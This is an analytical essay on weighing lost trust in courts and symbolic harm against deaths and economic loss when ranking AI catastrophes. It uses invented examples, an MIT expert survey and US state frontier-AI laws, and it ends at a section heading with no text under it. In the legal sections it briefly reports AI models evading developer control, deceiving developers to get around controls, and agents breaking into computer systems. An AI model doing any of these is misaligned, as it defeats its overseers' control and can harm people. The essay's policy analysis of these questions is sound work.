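# Weighing Lost Trust and Symbolic Harm Against Deaths and Economic Loss in Rankings of AI Catastrophes

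## What is being compared, and two events to compare

Governments, AI companies and researchers rank the catastrophes that AI might cause so they can decide which to prepare for first. Deaths and property damage are easier to compare because they can be counted. In other catastrophes, most of the damage would be lost confidence in courts, elections or government, or people being treated as if they had no standing. Anyone ranking catastrophes has to decide how much weight to give this kind of damage relative to a death, and those who have tried have used very different methods.

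Two invented events show the difficulty. Both happen in a country of 10 million adults.

In Event A, an AI system acting on its own launches a cyberattack on hospitals. The attack kills 200 people and destroys $2 billion of property.

In Event B, it comes out that the courts have relied for years on evidence that people forged with AI. Nobody dies, and the direct costs are $50 million. But the share of adults who trust the courts falls from 60% to 40% and stays there for five years. (One dollar counts as one Swiss franc throughout, since Switzerland is a country that has put a price on lost public confidence.)

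A 20-point fall means two million adults stop trusting the courts, or 10 million person-years of lost trust over the five years. This calculation treats trust as all-or-nothing when it is a matter of degree, but it gives a quantity to work with.

Confidence in the courts can fall as far as it does in Event B, even in a rich democracy. The event's starting figure is ordinary. Gallup's *Britons' Trust in Courts and Police Declines* reports that median confidence in the courts across 30 liberal democracies was 58% in 2025. British confidence fell 12 points that year, to 57%. Gallup's *Americans Pass Judgment on Their Courts* (2024) reports a larger drop in the United States, of 24 points in four years, to 35%. The few countries where confidence fell further over a similar span include Myanmar around the return of military rule and Syria on the way into civil war. Gallup's explanations include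 the legal cases against Donald Trump and the backlog in British courts, but not AI, so the polls don't show whether forged evidence could cause such a fall.

The closest real case is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 housing dispute in California. The plaintiffs submitted video testimony in which the speaker's face was oddly blank. The judge demanded the metadata, concluded that AI had produced at least two of the exhibits, and dismissed the case. According to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*, the court lacked the time, money and expertise to check the remaining exhibits, and held that deepfakes significantly erode public confidence in the judicial system.

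Known cases are still rare. In March 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, released a survey of 931 judges, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026). Fifteen of them reported running into deepfake issues, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). But judges can only report forgeries that somebody noticed, so the survey would miss a case like Event B, in which the forgery goes undetected.

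### Three things inside "non-fatal harm"

"Non-fatal harm", the obvious label for Event B, covers at least three different kinds of harm. People who disagree about Event B are often thinking of different ones.

The instrumental harm of lost trust is the later deaths, illness and economic loss that occur because people no longer trust an institution. After Event B, a woman with threatening voicemails from a former partner may decide that no court will believe them, and not go to the police. A firm that doubts the courts will enforce a contract may ask for cash up front or refuse the deal. Guilty defendants can also call real evidence fake, a tactic that lawyers call the liar's dividend. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a Canadian case, *R. v. Flett*, in which the accused said that Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun were deepfakes. The court was not persuaded,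 but a jury that had just lived through Event B might be easier to persuade.

These knock-on losses are also deaths and money, but they come later and are harder to trace. Nobody dies in Event B itself, but people may die as a result of it over the next five years. If someone could measure these losses, they would be counted the same way as the losses from Event A and would raise no new question of principle.

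Suppose someone measured these effects and found none. Crimes get reported and contracts get signed, but two million more adults believe their courts are unreliable. Anyone who thinks the country is still worse off must hold that trust is valuable in itself. In support of that view, living under institutions one can believe in seems to be part of a good civic life, much as having friends is worth more than the favours they do. The objection is that trust is only worth having when the institution deserves it. In Event B the courts did rely on forgeries, so the people who lose faith in them are getting something right. If the forgeries had never come to light, trust would have stayed at 60%, and an assessor who looked only at trust would have wrongly recorded no harm. Anyone who gives trust its own weight therefore has to say whether they are weighing the fall in confidence or the conduct that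 justified it.

Symbolic harm is the badness that an event is said to have because of what it expresses or stands for, apart from its further effects. A courtroom stands for the promise that the state will find out the truth before it punishes anyone, so AI-generated lies there may trouble people who will never set foot in one. Expressive harm is the kind of symbolic harm done when an action or policy treats people as having lesser standing, and philosophers have rival accounts of it. In Florida, a woman spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her, according to EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence*, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. She presumably lost little in wages. The expressive harm would be that the authorities locked her up because of messages that nobody had properly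 checked. Event B could contain thousands of people in her position. A sceptic will reply that once the assessor has counted their distress, lost time and lost trust, there is no further harm to count.

Researchers who catalogue AI harms do separate some of these. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to identify 69 specific harms in nine groups. It has separate entries for loss of life, property damage, institutional trust loss, dignity loss and breach of norms. But some of the definitions combine a harm with its consequences. "Institutional trust loss" includes weakened checks and balances as well as the erosion of trust, and "dignity loss" includes the broken relationships and public stigma that follow from disrespect. This isn't a problem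 for labelling incidents, since one incident can carry several labels, but it can lead to double counting when ranking them. An assessor who scores both the fall in trust and the crimes it made possible may have counted the same harm twice in Event B.

A catalogue also leaves out how much each harm matters. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviews 86 documents and extracts 13 categories of risk, including "Democracy", which covers the erosion of public trust in institutions. The categories are listed alphabetically, from "Control" to "Warfare", on the ground that their relative importance may vary with time and context. That is candid, but such a list gives little help to a minister who has to divide a budget among the risks.

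### Likelihood, severity and three ways to combine harms

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If Event A had a 1% chance of happening in a given year and Event B had a 5% chance, A would be the larger risk only if it were more than five times as severe as B. Nobody knows the true chance of either event, so it is simplest to treat them as equally likely and compare only their severity.

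Assessors usually combine deaths, money and trust into a single judgment of severity in one of three ways. Under a threshold rule, an event qualifies as a catastrophe if any one of its harms exceeds a set level. Under a maximum rule, the event is rated as severe as its worst single harm. Under a weighted sum, the assessor scores every harm, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

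These can give three different answers about the same events. In this example, a chemical leak, a long blackout and a failure of the payments system each get a made-up score from 0 to 10 for each kind of harm. The threshold is 7, and the weights are equal.

| Event | Deaths | Money | Trust | Crosses 7? | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 9 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 9 | 11 |
| Long blackout | 7 | 7 | 6 | Yes | 7 | 20 |
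| Payments failure | 6 | 6 | 6 | No | 6 | 18 |

The threshold rule ranks the leak and the blackout equally and excludes the payments failure. The leak is the worst of the three events under the maximum rule but the least bad under the sum, where it ranks well below the payments failure.

Thresholds suit lawmakers because a company can tell whether a duty applies to it, but 99 deaths and 100 deaths may fall on opposite sides of a line. The maximum rule prevents low scores in other columns from making a terrible death toll look moderate, but it ignores every column except the worst. The sum counts every column, so it depends heavily on the weights. In the table, the leak overtakes the blackout once a point for deaths is weighted more than 5.5 times as heavily as a point in any other column.

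All three methods compare deaths with trust, but the maximum and the thresholds do so earlier and less visibly than the weighted sum. To call 9 for deaths a higher maximum than 7 for trust, somebody must already have decided which death toll and which loss of trust deserve the same score. Setting thresholds involves the same decision, plus a choice about which harms get a threshold at all. A law with thresholds at 100 deaths and $1 billion in losses covers Event A on both counts but misses Event B. If the law also had a threshold at a 15-point fall in trust, it would cover both events.

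### The price of a death

Economists' standard way to compare deaths with money is the value of a statistical life, the sum that a society is willing to spend to prevent one expected death, derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* illustrates the calculation with 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $5 million. Researchers estimate what people would pay from surveys, or from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs.

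The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a higher American figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, the 200 deaths in Event A come to $2.84 billion, and the whole event to $4.84 billion.

People often object that no sum of money is worth a human life, and the White House budget office partly agrees. Its 2003 guidance, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, warns that the dollar figure for a life does not apply to identifiable people or to large risks, and only helps to describe the benefits of a regulation. The figure therefore suits Event A reasonably well before the attack, when each of 10 million adults faces a 1 in 50,000 chance of death, but poorly afterwards, when the 200 people killed can be identified.

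The number is also partly a policy choice. In 2009 the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used nearly $7.9 million. In 2003 the EPA tried valuing older people's lives at 37% less than younger people's, and abandoned the idea after critics called it a "senior death discount". Hospital patients tend to be old, and if the same discount were applied to all 200 victims in Event A, the total would fall by about $1 billion.

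A severity scale is a table that sorts events into levels of seriousness. Each level has anchors, which are descriptions that define it for each kind of harm. MIT researchers have asked experts to use a scale with anchors for deaths, money and democracy. Dividing one anchor by another at the same level gives the implied exchange rate, which is the amount of money or lost trust that the scale places at the same level as one death. Few people who write a severity scale set out to create such rates, but the anchors imply them anyway. Suppose the anchors for one level are 100 deaths, $1 billion of damage and a 10-point fall in trust in the courts. One death then equals $10 million. In a country of 10 million adults, a 10-point fall means that a million people stop trusting the courts, so one death also equals 10,000 people losing that trust, at $1,000 each.

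Such rates are rough. If a level covers 100 to 1,000 deaths and $1 billion to $10 billion in losses, the rate could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million per death. Working out the rates is still useful, because an author who would never have written "$1,000 per person" can then decide whether to stand by that figure.

The same arithmetic can be done in reverse. American agencies sometimes use a break-even analysis to work out how much a benefit would have to be worth to justify the cost of a rule. For the two events, the gap is $4.84 billion minus Event B's direct costs of $50 million, or $4.79 billion. Spread over 10 million person-years of lost trust, that is $479 per person per year. Someone should rank B above A if they think a year of one adult's lost trust in the courts, with everything that follows from it, is worse than losing $479, and A above B if they think it is less bad.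 Much of the difficulty in ranking the events is that most people have no firm view about such a number.

### What depends on the ranking

The order matters because tests, reporting duties and funding tend to follow it. If a regulator or a company classes a harm as catastrophic, developers may have to test for it before they release a model, and to report incidents that come close to causing it. Harms not classed as catastrophic get whatever attention is left.

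Something similar happens to harms that have no price. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA published a rule on power plant turbines and stopped assigning a dollar value to the health damage from fine particles and ozone. The agency had earlier estimated that cleaning up fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year. The EPA's reason, that the dollar estimates were too uncertain, was respectable, and its press secretary said the agency was still considering the health benefits. But the rule still stated industry's costs in dollars. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, told GBH that benefits without a similarly concrete figure are easier to ignore. An assessor who enters Event B at its direct costs and describes the loss of trust in words runs the same risk, because the table will show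 $50 million while the two million people appear only in the notes.

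## The MIT expert survey: one scale for deaths, money and democracy

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT survey that appeared in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. The risks range from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, so the experts needed a common measure of harm. The survey's scale puts a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy at the same level.

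The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This clears up disagreements caused only by misreading the question and makes experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 people rated one risk and 34 rated another. They had 100 points per risk to spread over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who expected a risk to kill a few dozen people, but thought it might kill millions, could put 80 points on level 3 and 20 on level 5. Everyone did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies do no more about AI risks than they do already. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective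 efforts to reduce them.

Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
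| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or between states.

The scores for false information and AI-enabled weapons are only 0.05 points apart, although false information sounds much milder. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, defines it as AI systems inadvertently generating or spreading incorrect or deceptive information.

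Part of the explanation is that the average treats the five levels as evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to land on level 3 and kill at most 99 people scores 3. A risk with an even chance of doing negligible harm or killing a million people also scores 3, although its expected death toll is 500,000. Experts gave false information a much lower chance of catastrophe than weapons, so more points on the levels just below presumably made up the difference. False information falls behind at least six other risks when they are ranked by the chance of catastrophe instead.

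In the survey's headline finding, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. False information was not among those five, but no risk fell below 5%. All of these estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe.

### What sits beside what

The scale has ten columns, one for each kind of harm. Four of the columns matter most for comparing deaths with trust, and the top three levels are where the difficult comparisons are:

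| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions | From targeted harassment to incitement to violence, affecting thousands |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | From large-scale coordinated attacks to mass radicalization |
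| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | From societal breakdown to a global breakdown of truth and trust |

(The level 3 anchor is "casualties", but level 2 already covers severe injuries without loss of life, so level 3 presumably means deaths.)

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are hard, and ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale puts voter suppression across a whole country at the same level as 1 to 99 deaths, and an authoritarian takeover at the same level as 100 to a million deaths. The takeover anchor doesn't account for the country's size, so takeovers of Luxembourg and India are equally severe on this scale.

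No column covers trust in institutions. The word "trust" appears only in the level 5 anchor for toxic content, which describes a world where people can no longer tell what is true. An expert who wanted to record a large but not civilization-ending fall in trust would have to use a column meant for another harm.

Event A is easy to place. Its 200 deaths put it on level 4, and so does its $2 billion of property damage.

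Event B takes more judgment. It scores 1 for deaths and 3 for its $50 million in costs. The forgeries undermined the courts, which are a democratic institution. That suggests level 3 for democratic norms, although the anchor also mentions voter suppression and there was none. If the forged evidence led to thousands of wrongful arrests and convictions, Event B would also score 3 for human and civil rights. Level 4 would be hard to justify because the courts are still sitting, most of the adults who trusted them still do, and nobody has seized power, though an assessor could argue for it by calling the scandal a "breakdown of democratic institutions".

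So Event A ranks one level above Event B. The two million people who stopped trusting the courts don't affect this ranking, because the $50 million alone puts Event B on level 3.

### A death for $100,000

The anchors at level 5 are $100 billion and 1 million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, is 142 times higher. At that value, a loss of $100 billion would be as bad as about 7,000 deaths.

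The rate also changes from one part of the scale to another:

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Money | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bottom of level 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The drop happens within level 4, where deaths rise 10,000-fold from bottom to top but economic losses rise only 100-fold. This seems unintended. It is hard to see why a death should be worth a hundredth as much because many other people died too.

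The $100,000 figure could be defended on the grounds that the level 5 anchor for financial loss describes "economic collapse", which would also cause deaths through poverty and failing health services. The dollar figure would then partly represent those deaths. But an expert following the scale would have to count any loss of that size, including a fairly painless one. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The scale would therefore treat one engineer's loss of a year's pay as equal to one death.

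The threshold for catastrophic financial loss was originally $10 billion, which would have valued a death even lower, at $10,000. Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they completed the survey and found the threshold too low. Some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, and other research on global catastrophes tended to start at $100 billion or more. Raising the threshold made sense for a survey, because a level that ordinary cybercrime has already reached can't be used to distinguish the risks. But the threshold was raised partly because such losses are common, and how common they are has no bearing on how bad they are compared with a death.

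The change also left a gap in the scale. Level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. One expert asked what to do about losses in this range. The researchers had decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

The scale's origins help explain these problems. Saeri and colleagues adapted it from the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and from severity scales by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the study. CSET separates tangible harms, such as deaths and damage, from intangible ones, such as violations of rights and harm to democracy. The MIT scale loosely keeps this split, using numbers for most of the tangible harms and mainly descriptions for the intangible ones. Mylius's scales are for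 scoring AI incidents. When someone scores an incident separately for each kind of harm, a 4 for privacy only has to be worse than a 3 for privacy, and it doesn't have to be as severe as a 4 for deaths. The MIT survey required people to compare scores across kinds of harm, which only works if the same score represents the same severity for each.

### The worst harm sets the level

Most AI risks could do several kinds of harm at once. For these, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest severity level. This is the maximum rule from the previous section.

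The rule is useful mainly because it prevents double counting. An assessor who uses only the worst column doesn't add the fall in trust to the crimes that follow from it.

But suppose Events A and B happened in the same country in the same week. The combined event, with hospitals in ruins and courts discredited, would still be on level 4, the same as Event A alone. Event A would also be on level 4 if the attack had killed nobody, because $2 billion of damage is enough for that level. A weighted sum of the kind Switzerland uses would give a different total in each of these cases.

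The rule also gives the most influence to whichever column has the lowest threshold. The economic threshold is very low, at $100,000 per death, and for some risks $100 billion of losses may be much easier to reach than a million deaths or the end of democracy. The headline finding about 18 of the 24 risks could therefore mostly reflect economic losses. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Their own experts were AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from the experts and how much from the definition.

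The experts' written reasons show how differently they used the columns. To explain a severe rating for false information, one expert cited scams, which cost close to $10 billion a year in Australia alone, and then the cost of misinformation during the Covid pandemic and in trade disputes. Another wrote that false information was "keeping fascist governments in power". Both answers went into the same average of 3.44, although the first is mostly about money and the second is about tyranny and war.

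Power centralization is an even clearer case. Some experts certainly fear for democracy, as readers would naturally assume from its high score, but one expert rated it "severe" because big AI companies might squeeze out highly valued start-ups, whose investors and creditors could lose between $100 million and $10 billion. This answer is correct under the maximum rule, and it puts those losses on the same level as an authoritarian takeover.

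The expert who cited the scams treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, which is the $100 billion threshold spread over five years. That is a fair reading of the question, which asked what harm each risk would cause over the whole period. But it means that millions of small frauds can add up to a catastrophe even if no single event would be major news. Events A and B each happen once, whereas the survey's scores can include years of accumulated losses. If forged evidence kept turning up in one country's courts after another, the total cost could reach a higher level than Event B does, because of legal bills rather than lost trust.

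### What the ranking shows about trust

The survey is still some useful evidence about trust. People who study false information expect the harm to fall between "substantial" and "severe", and they could see each other's reasons before settling on that. But the result doesn't mean they consider lost trust as bad as mass death, because the points don't show which column an expert had in mind.

Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm because it was easy to quantify, and may have imagined different routes to the same threshold. They also doubt that the anchors are equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If they are right, the scale understates the worst political outcomes by a factor of about 100, and a risk that threatened democracy alone would score too low next to one that threatened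 lives. Experts may also find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching a threshold than a slow social change doing so, which would push scores in the same direction.

None of the 24 risks is "loss of trust in institutions" either. Event B, in which people forged evidence with AI, belongs partly under fraud, partly under disinformation and partly under "loss of consensus reality", the risk that personalized misinformation will leave people without a shared set of facts. It hardly fits under false information, the only risk about false beliefs to reach the top five, because the forgery was deliberate. That risk is therefore probably the wrong one to look at for a case like Event B.

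A separate question gives a better hint of what the experts care about. All of them chose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24, without using the severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. So two risks to shared truth were among the top five concerns, but neither was in the top five for severity.

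Saeri and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for this gap. Experts may worry about a kind of damage that the scale doesn't capture, or risks outside a person's own field may be more vivid. The two questions also went to different groups, because only specialists rated a risk's severity while everybody could name it as a concern. And someone can be very concerned about a moderate harm that seems certain. The gap is consistent with experts giving trust more weight than the scale does, but showing this would require a better-designed question.

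Even an expert who cares a great deal about consensus reality may not value it for its own sake. The expert who wrote about it most forcefully argued that markets, democracies and international law cannot function without it, and cited the harm from the war in Ukraine, trade wars and the pandemic as support. Those harms are consequences of losing consensus reality, so they should be counted under deaths and money rather than lost trust.

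The survey would be much more useful with one small addition, asking experts which column decided their rating of each risk. The researchers could then report how much of each score came from deaths, money and politics. Saeri and colleagues propose a more ambitious step, a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors themselves. That would probably remove oddities such as the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. It is less clear that AI specialists should decide how many deaths are as bad as an authoritarian takeover. They know more than most people about how AI might cause one, but that doesn't make them better judges of how bad it would be.

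### Ranking without a common unit

A survey can avoid implying exchange rates between harms by having no anchors. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report* rate the severity of many risks, including misinformation and armed conflict, without a common unit such as deaths or dollars, so their ratings don't imply that a death is equivalent to $100,000. But if misinformation ranks above armed conflict, a reader can't tell whether the respondents expect misinformation to kill people, think it is worse than killing people, or had no particular comparison in mind. Each respondent still applies weights, but readers can't see them. The MIT scale at least makes its weights visible, so others can criticize them.

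In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to rank harms using only judgments of which is worse. They argue that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. A method that needs only the order should therefore be more reliable than one that needs numbers.

They worked from 816 expert annotations of real AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and a group that suffered it. For their main test, they ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists (1) up to users (6), vulnerable groups (7), government (8) and the general public (9). A type of harm gets a high score if it mostly falls on groups with high numbers. The score is the area under a curve, which with nine groups equals the average rank of the groups harmed minus a half, all divided by nine.

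Political and economic harm ranked first at 0.85, ahead of physical harm at 0.73, and financial and business harm ranked last at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms both need urgent attention, the political ones because they erode public trust. This seems to support taking Event B very seriously.

The support is weak, though, because the result follows largely from the order of the groups. A score of 0.85 corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2, so the political harms in the data fell mostly on government and the general public, the two groups the researchers had placed at the top. They describe their order as illustrative and invite users to choose another. When they calculated scores under the most and least favourable orders, political and physical harm each ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They also found that the ranking stayed stable when they swapped neighbouring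 groups up to five times, but moving the general public from the top of the order to the bottom would take eight swaps.

The method also ignores how much harm each group suffered. Suppose annotators record Event A as harming vulnerable groups (the patients) and government (the hospitals) equally. Event A's average rank is then 7.5 and its score is 0.78. If they record Event B as harming government and the general public equally, its average rank is 8.5 and its score is 0.89. Event B therefore outranks Event A, the reverse of the result on the MIT scale. It would still do so if the attack on the hospitals had killed 200,000 people instead of 200.

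Someone could reasonably put the general public last instead, arguing that a harm spread over everybody is usually slight for each person. Every other group then moves up one place. Event A rises to 0.89, Event B drops to 0.50, and the hospitals come first again.

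## What the law counts as an AI catastrophe in the United States and the European Union

A legislature that regulates AI only has to decide which risks are serious enough to put duties on companies. It can do that with a threshold, without scoring every risk as the MIT experts did. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a threshold, in nearly identical words. A risk of enough deaths, injuries or property damage can meet it, but a risk of lost trust can't, however large. The European Union's AI Act has a much broader definition, which includes harm to "the society as a whole" and sets no minimum.

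California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", but the plan can omit any risk outside the law's definition of that term.

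### California's definition, clause by clause

California's SB 53, as enacted, sets two tests for a catastrophic risk, one for the amount of harm and one for what the AI did. The text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The first test requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so serious burns to 51 people would be enough even if nobody died. Property can be intangible, so stolen funds and destroyed data presumably count.

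To pass the second test, that incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under the text of California's SB 53, an AI catastrophe must involve both a specified amount of harm and a specified type of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a widely available summary, lists these as alternatives. By that definition, an autonomous cyberattack that hurt nobody would count as a catastrophe.

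A developer can also ignore the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, the risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that its model did not materially contribute to. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of equity does not count as a loss of property.

A company's shares can lose more than $1 billion in value in an afternoon when investors lose confidence in it, but SB 53's equity clause stops such a loss from meeting the threshold. The clause therefore excludes one of the few direct measures of lost confidence in dollars. The losses to start-up shareholders that worried one of the MIT experts would not count toward the threshold.

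Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that transparency would improve public trust in AI, but they did not list the loss of that trust among the harms AI could cause.

The rules for reporting incidents follow the same pattern. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured, so the rules often don't cover AI agents that break into computer systems without hurting anyone, as happened in 2026. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if no damage results, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category covers only deception of the developer, so a model that lies to a court without hurting anyone does not trigger a report.

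### Twenty million dollars per person

The two thresholds in SB 53 imply a rate of $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. This is 1.4 times the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life and 200 times the rate at the top level of the MIT scale.

New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California. The final amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) repeals the version that the legislature first passed and replaces it with one modelled closely on California's law. It keeps the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, the single-incident rule and the exclusion of equity. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The enacted text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*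 (Illinois General Assembly), has the same two thresholds and list of conduct.

California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish their plans.

Earlier Californian bills had different thresholds. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "mass casualties" where SB 53 has a number:

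| Bill or law | People | Property | Implied value per person | Harm must come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Depends on what "mass" means | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | A single incident |
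| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | A single incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | A single incident |

SB 1047's $500 million damage threshold would have been equivalent to $50 million per casualty if "mass casualties" had meant 10 people, or $5 million if it had meant 100.

The $20 million figure should not be read as anyone's considered view of what a life is worth. In July 2025, the threshold for SB 53 was still more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September it was more than 50, while the $1 billion had stayed the same. This doubled the implied value of a person, though presumably not because legislators had come to value lives more highly. Most of the other amendments narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but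 this one made it easier for a deadly incident to qualify.

A legal trigger can cover several kinds of harm without requiring anyone to compare them. A legislator can decide how many deaths would justify making companies write a plan, then decide separately how much damage would, without weighing one against the other. The trigger also doesn't distinguish between harms above the threshold. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills five million both qualify, so legislators don't need to settle how much worse the second is.

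SB 53 leaves out trust altogether, but that doesn't mean legislators thought it worthless. Forging evidence was already a crime, and courts have their own rules for excluding forgeries. SB 53 was meant to fill a gap in the law rather than to list every harm AI might cause. The omission still affects what companies work on, because the law doesn't require their plans to cover a risk on the basis of lost trust, however great the loss.

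### The hospital attack and the forged evidence under American law

Event A qualifies if the AI system was a frontier model. Its 200 deaths and $2 billion of damage are well above both thresholds, and the listed conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks.

But if a criminal gang had directed the AI at every step, the attack would have had meaningful human oversight. The same 200 deaths would then fall outside the definition, unless the model had helped with one of the listed weapons or evaded someone's control. The July 2025 draft would have covered them because its list included assisting in a cyberattack. The narrow definition can therefore exclude mass death as well as lost trust.

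Event B fails nearly every part of the definition. Nobody dies, and the direct costs of $50 million are a twentieth of the threshold. People forged the evidence, so the AI wasn't acting without human oversight. The listed crimes include theft by false pretense but not forgery or perjury. A litigant who wins money with a forged contract may be guilty of something like theft by false pretense, but a human would still be directing the AI. Many of the forgers may also have used image or voice generators far too small to be frontier models.

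Putting a price on trust would solve only the first of these problems. Event B involves 10 million person-years of lost trust, and each would need to be worth $95 to bring the event's total cost to $1 billion, California's financial threshold. Someone who thinks trust in the courts is worth a couple of dollars a week to each citizen would therefore put Event B over that threshold. Event B would still not meet California's definition because of who did the forging, which crime it was and how long it went on.

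The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed might have covered lost trust. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, the bill had a clause that extended "critical harms" to other grave harms to public safety and security that were comparable in severity to those it listed. A lawyer could have argued that courts unable to tell real evidence from fake endanger public safety. But someone would then have had to decide whether two million people's lost trust was comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the clause included no method for making that comparison.

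Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated the largest models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, not because of that clause. Courts are a clear example of a high-risk setting. But the bill that followed still applied only to the largest models, and it dropped the clause.

### How the single-incident rule excludes slow erosion

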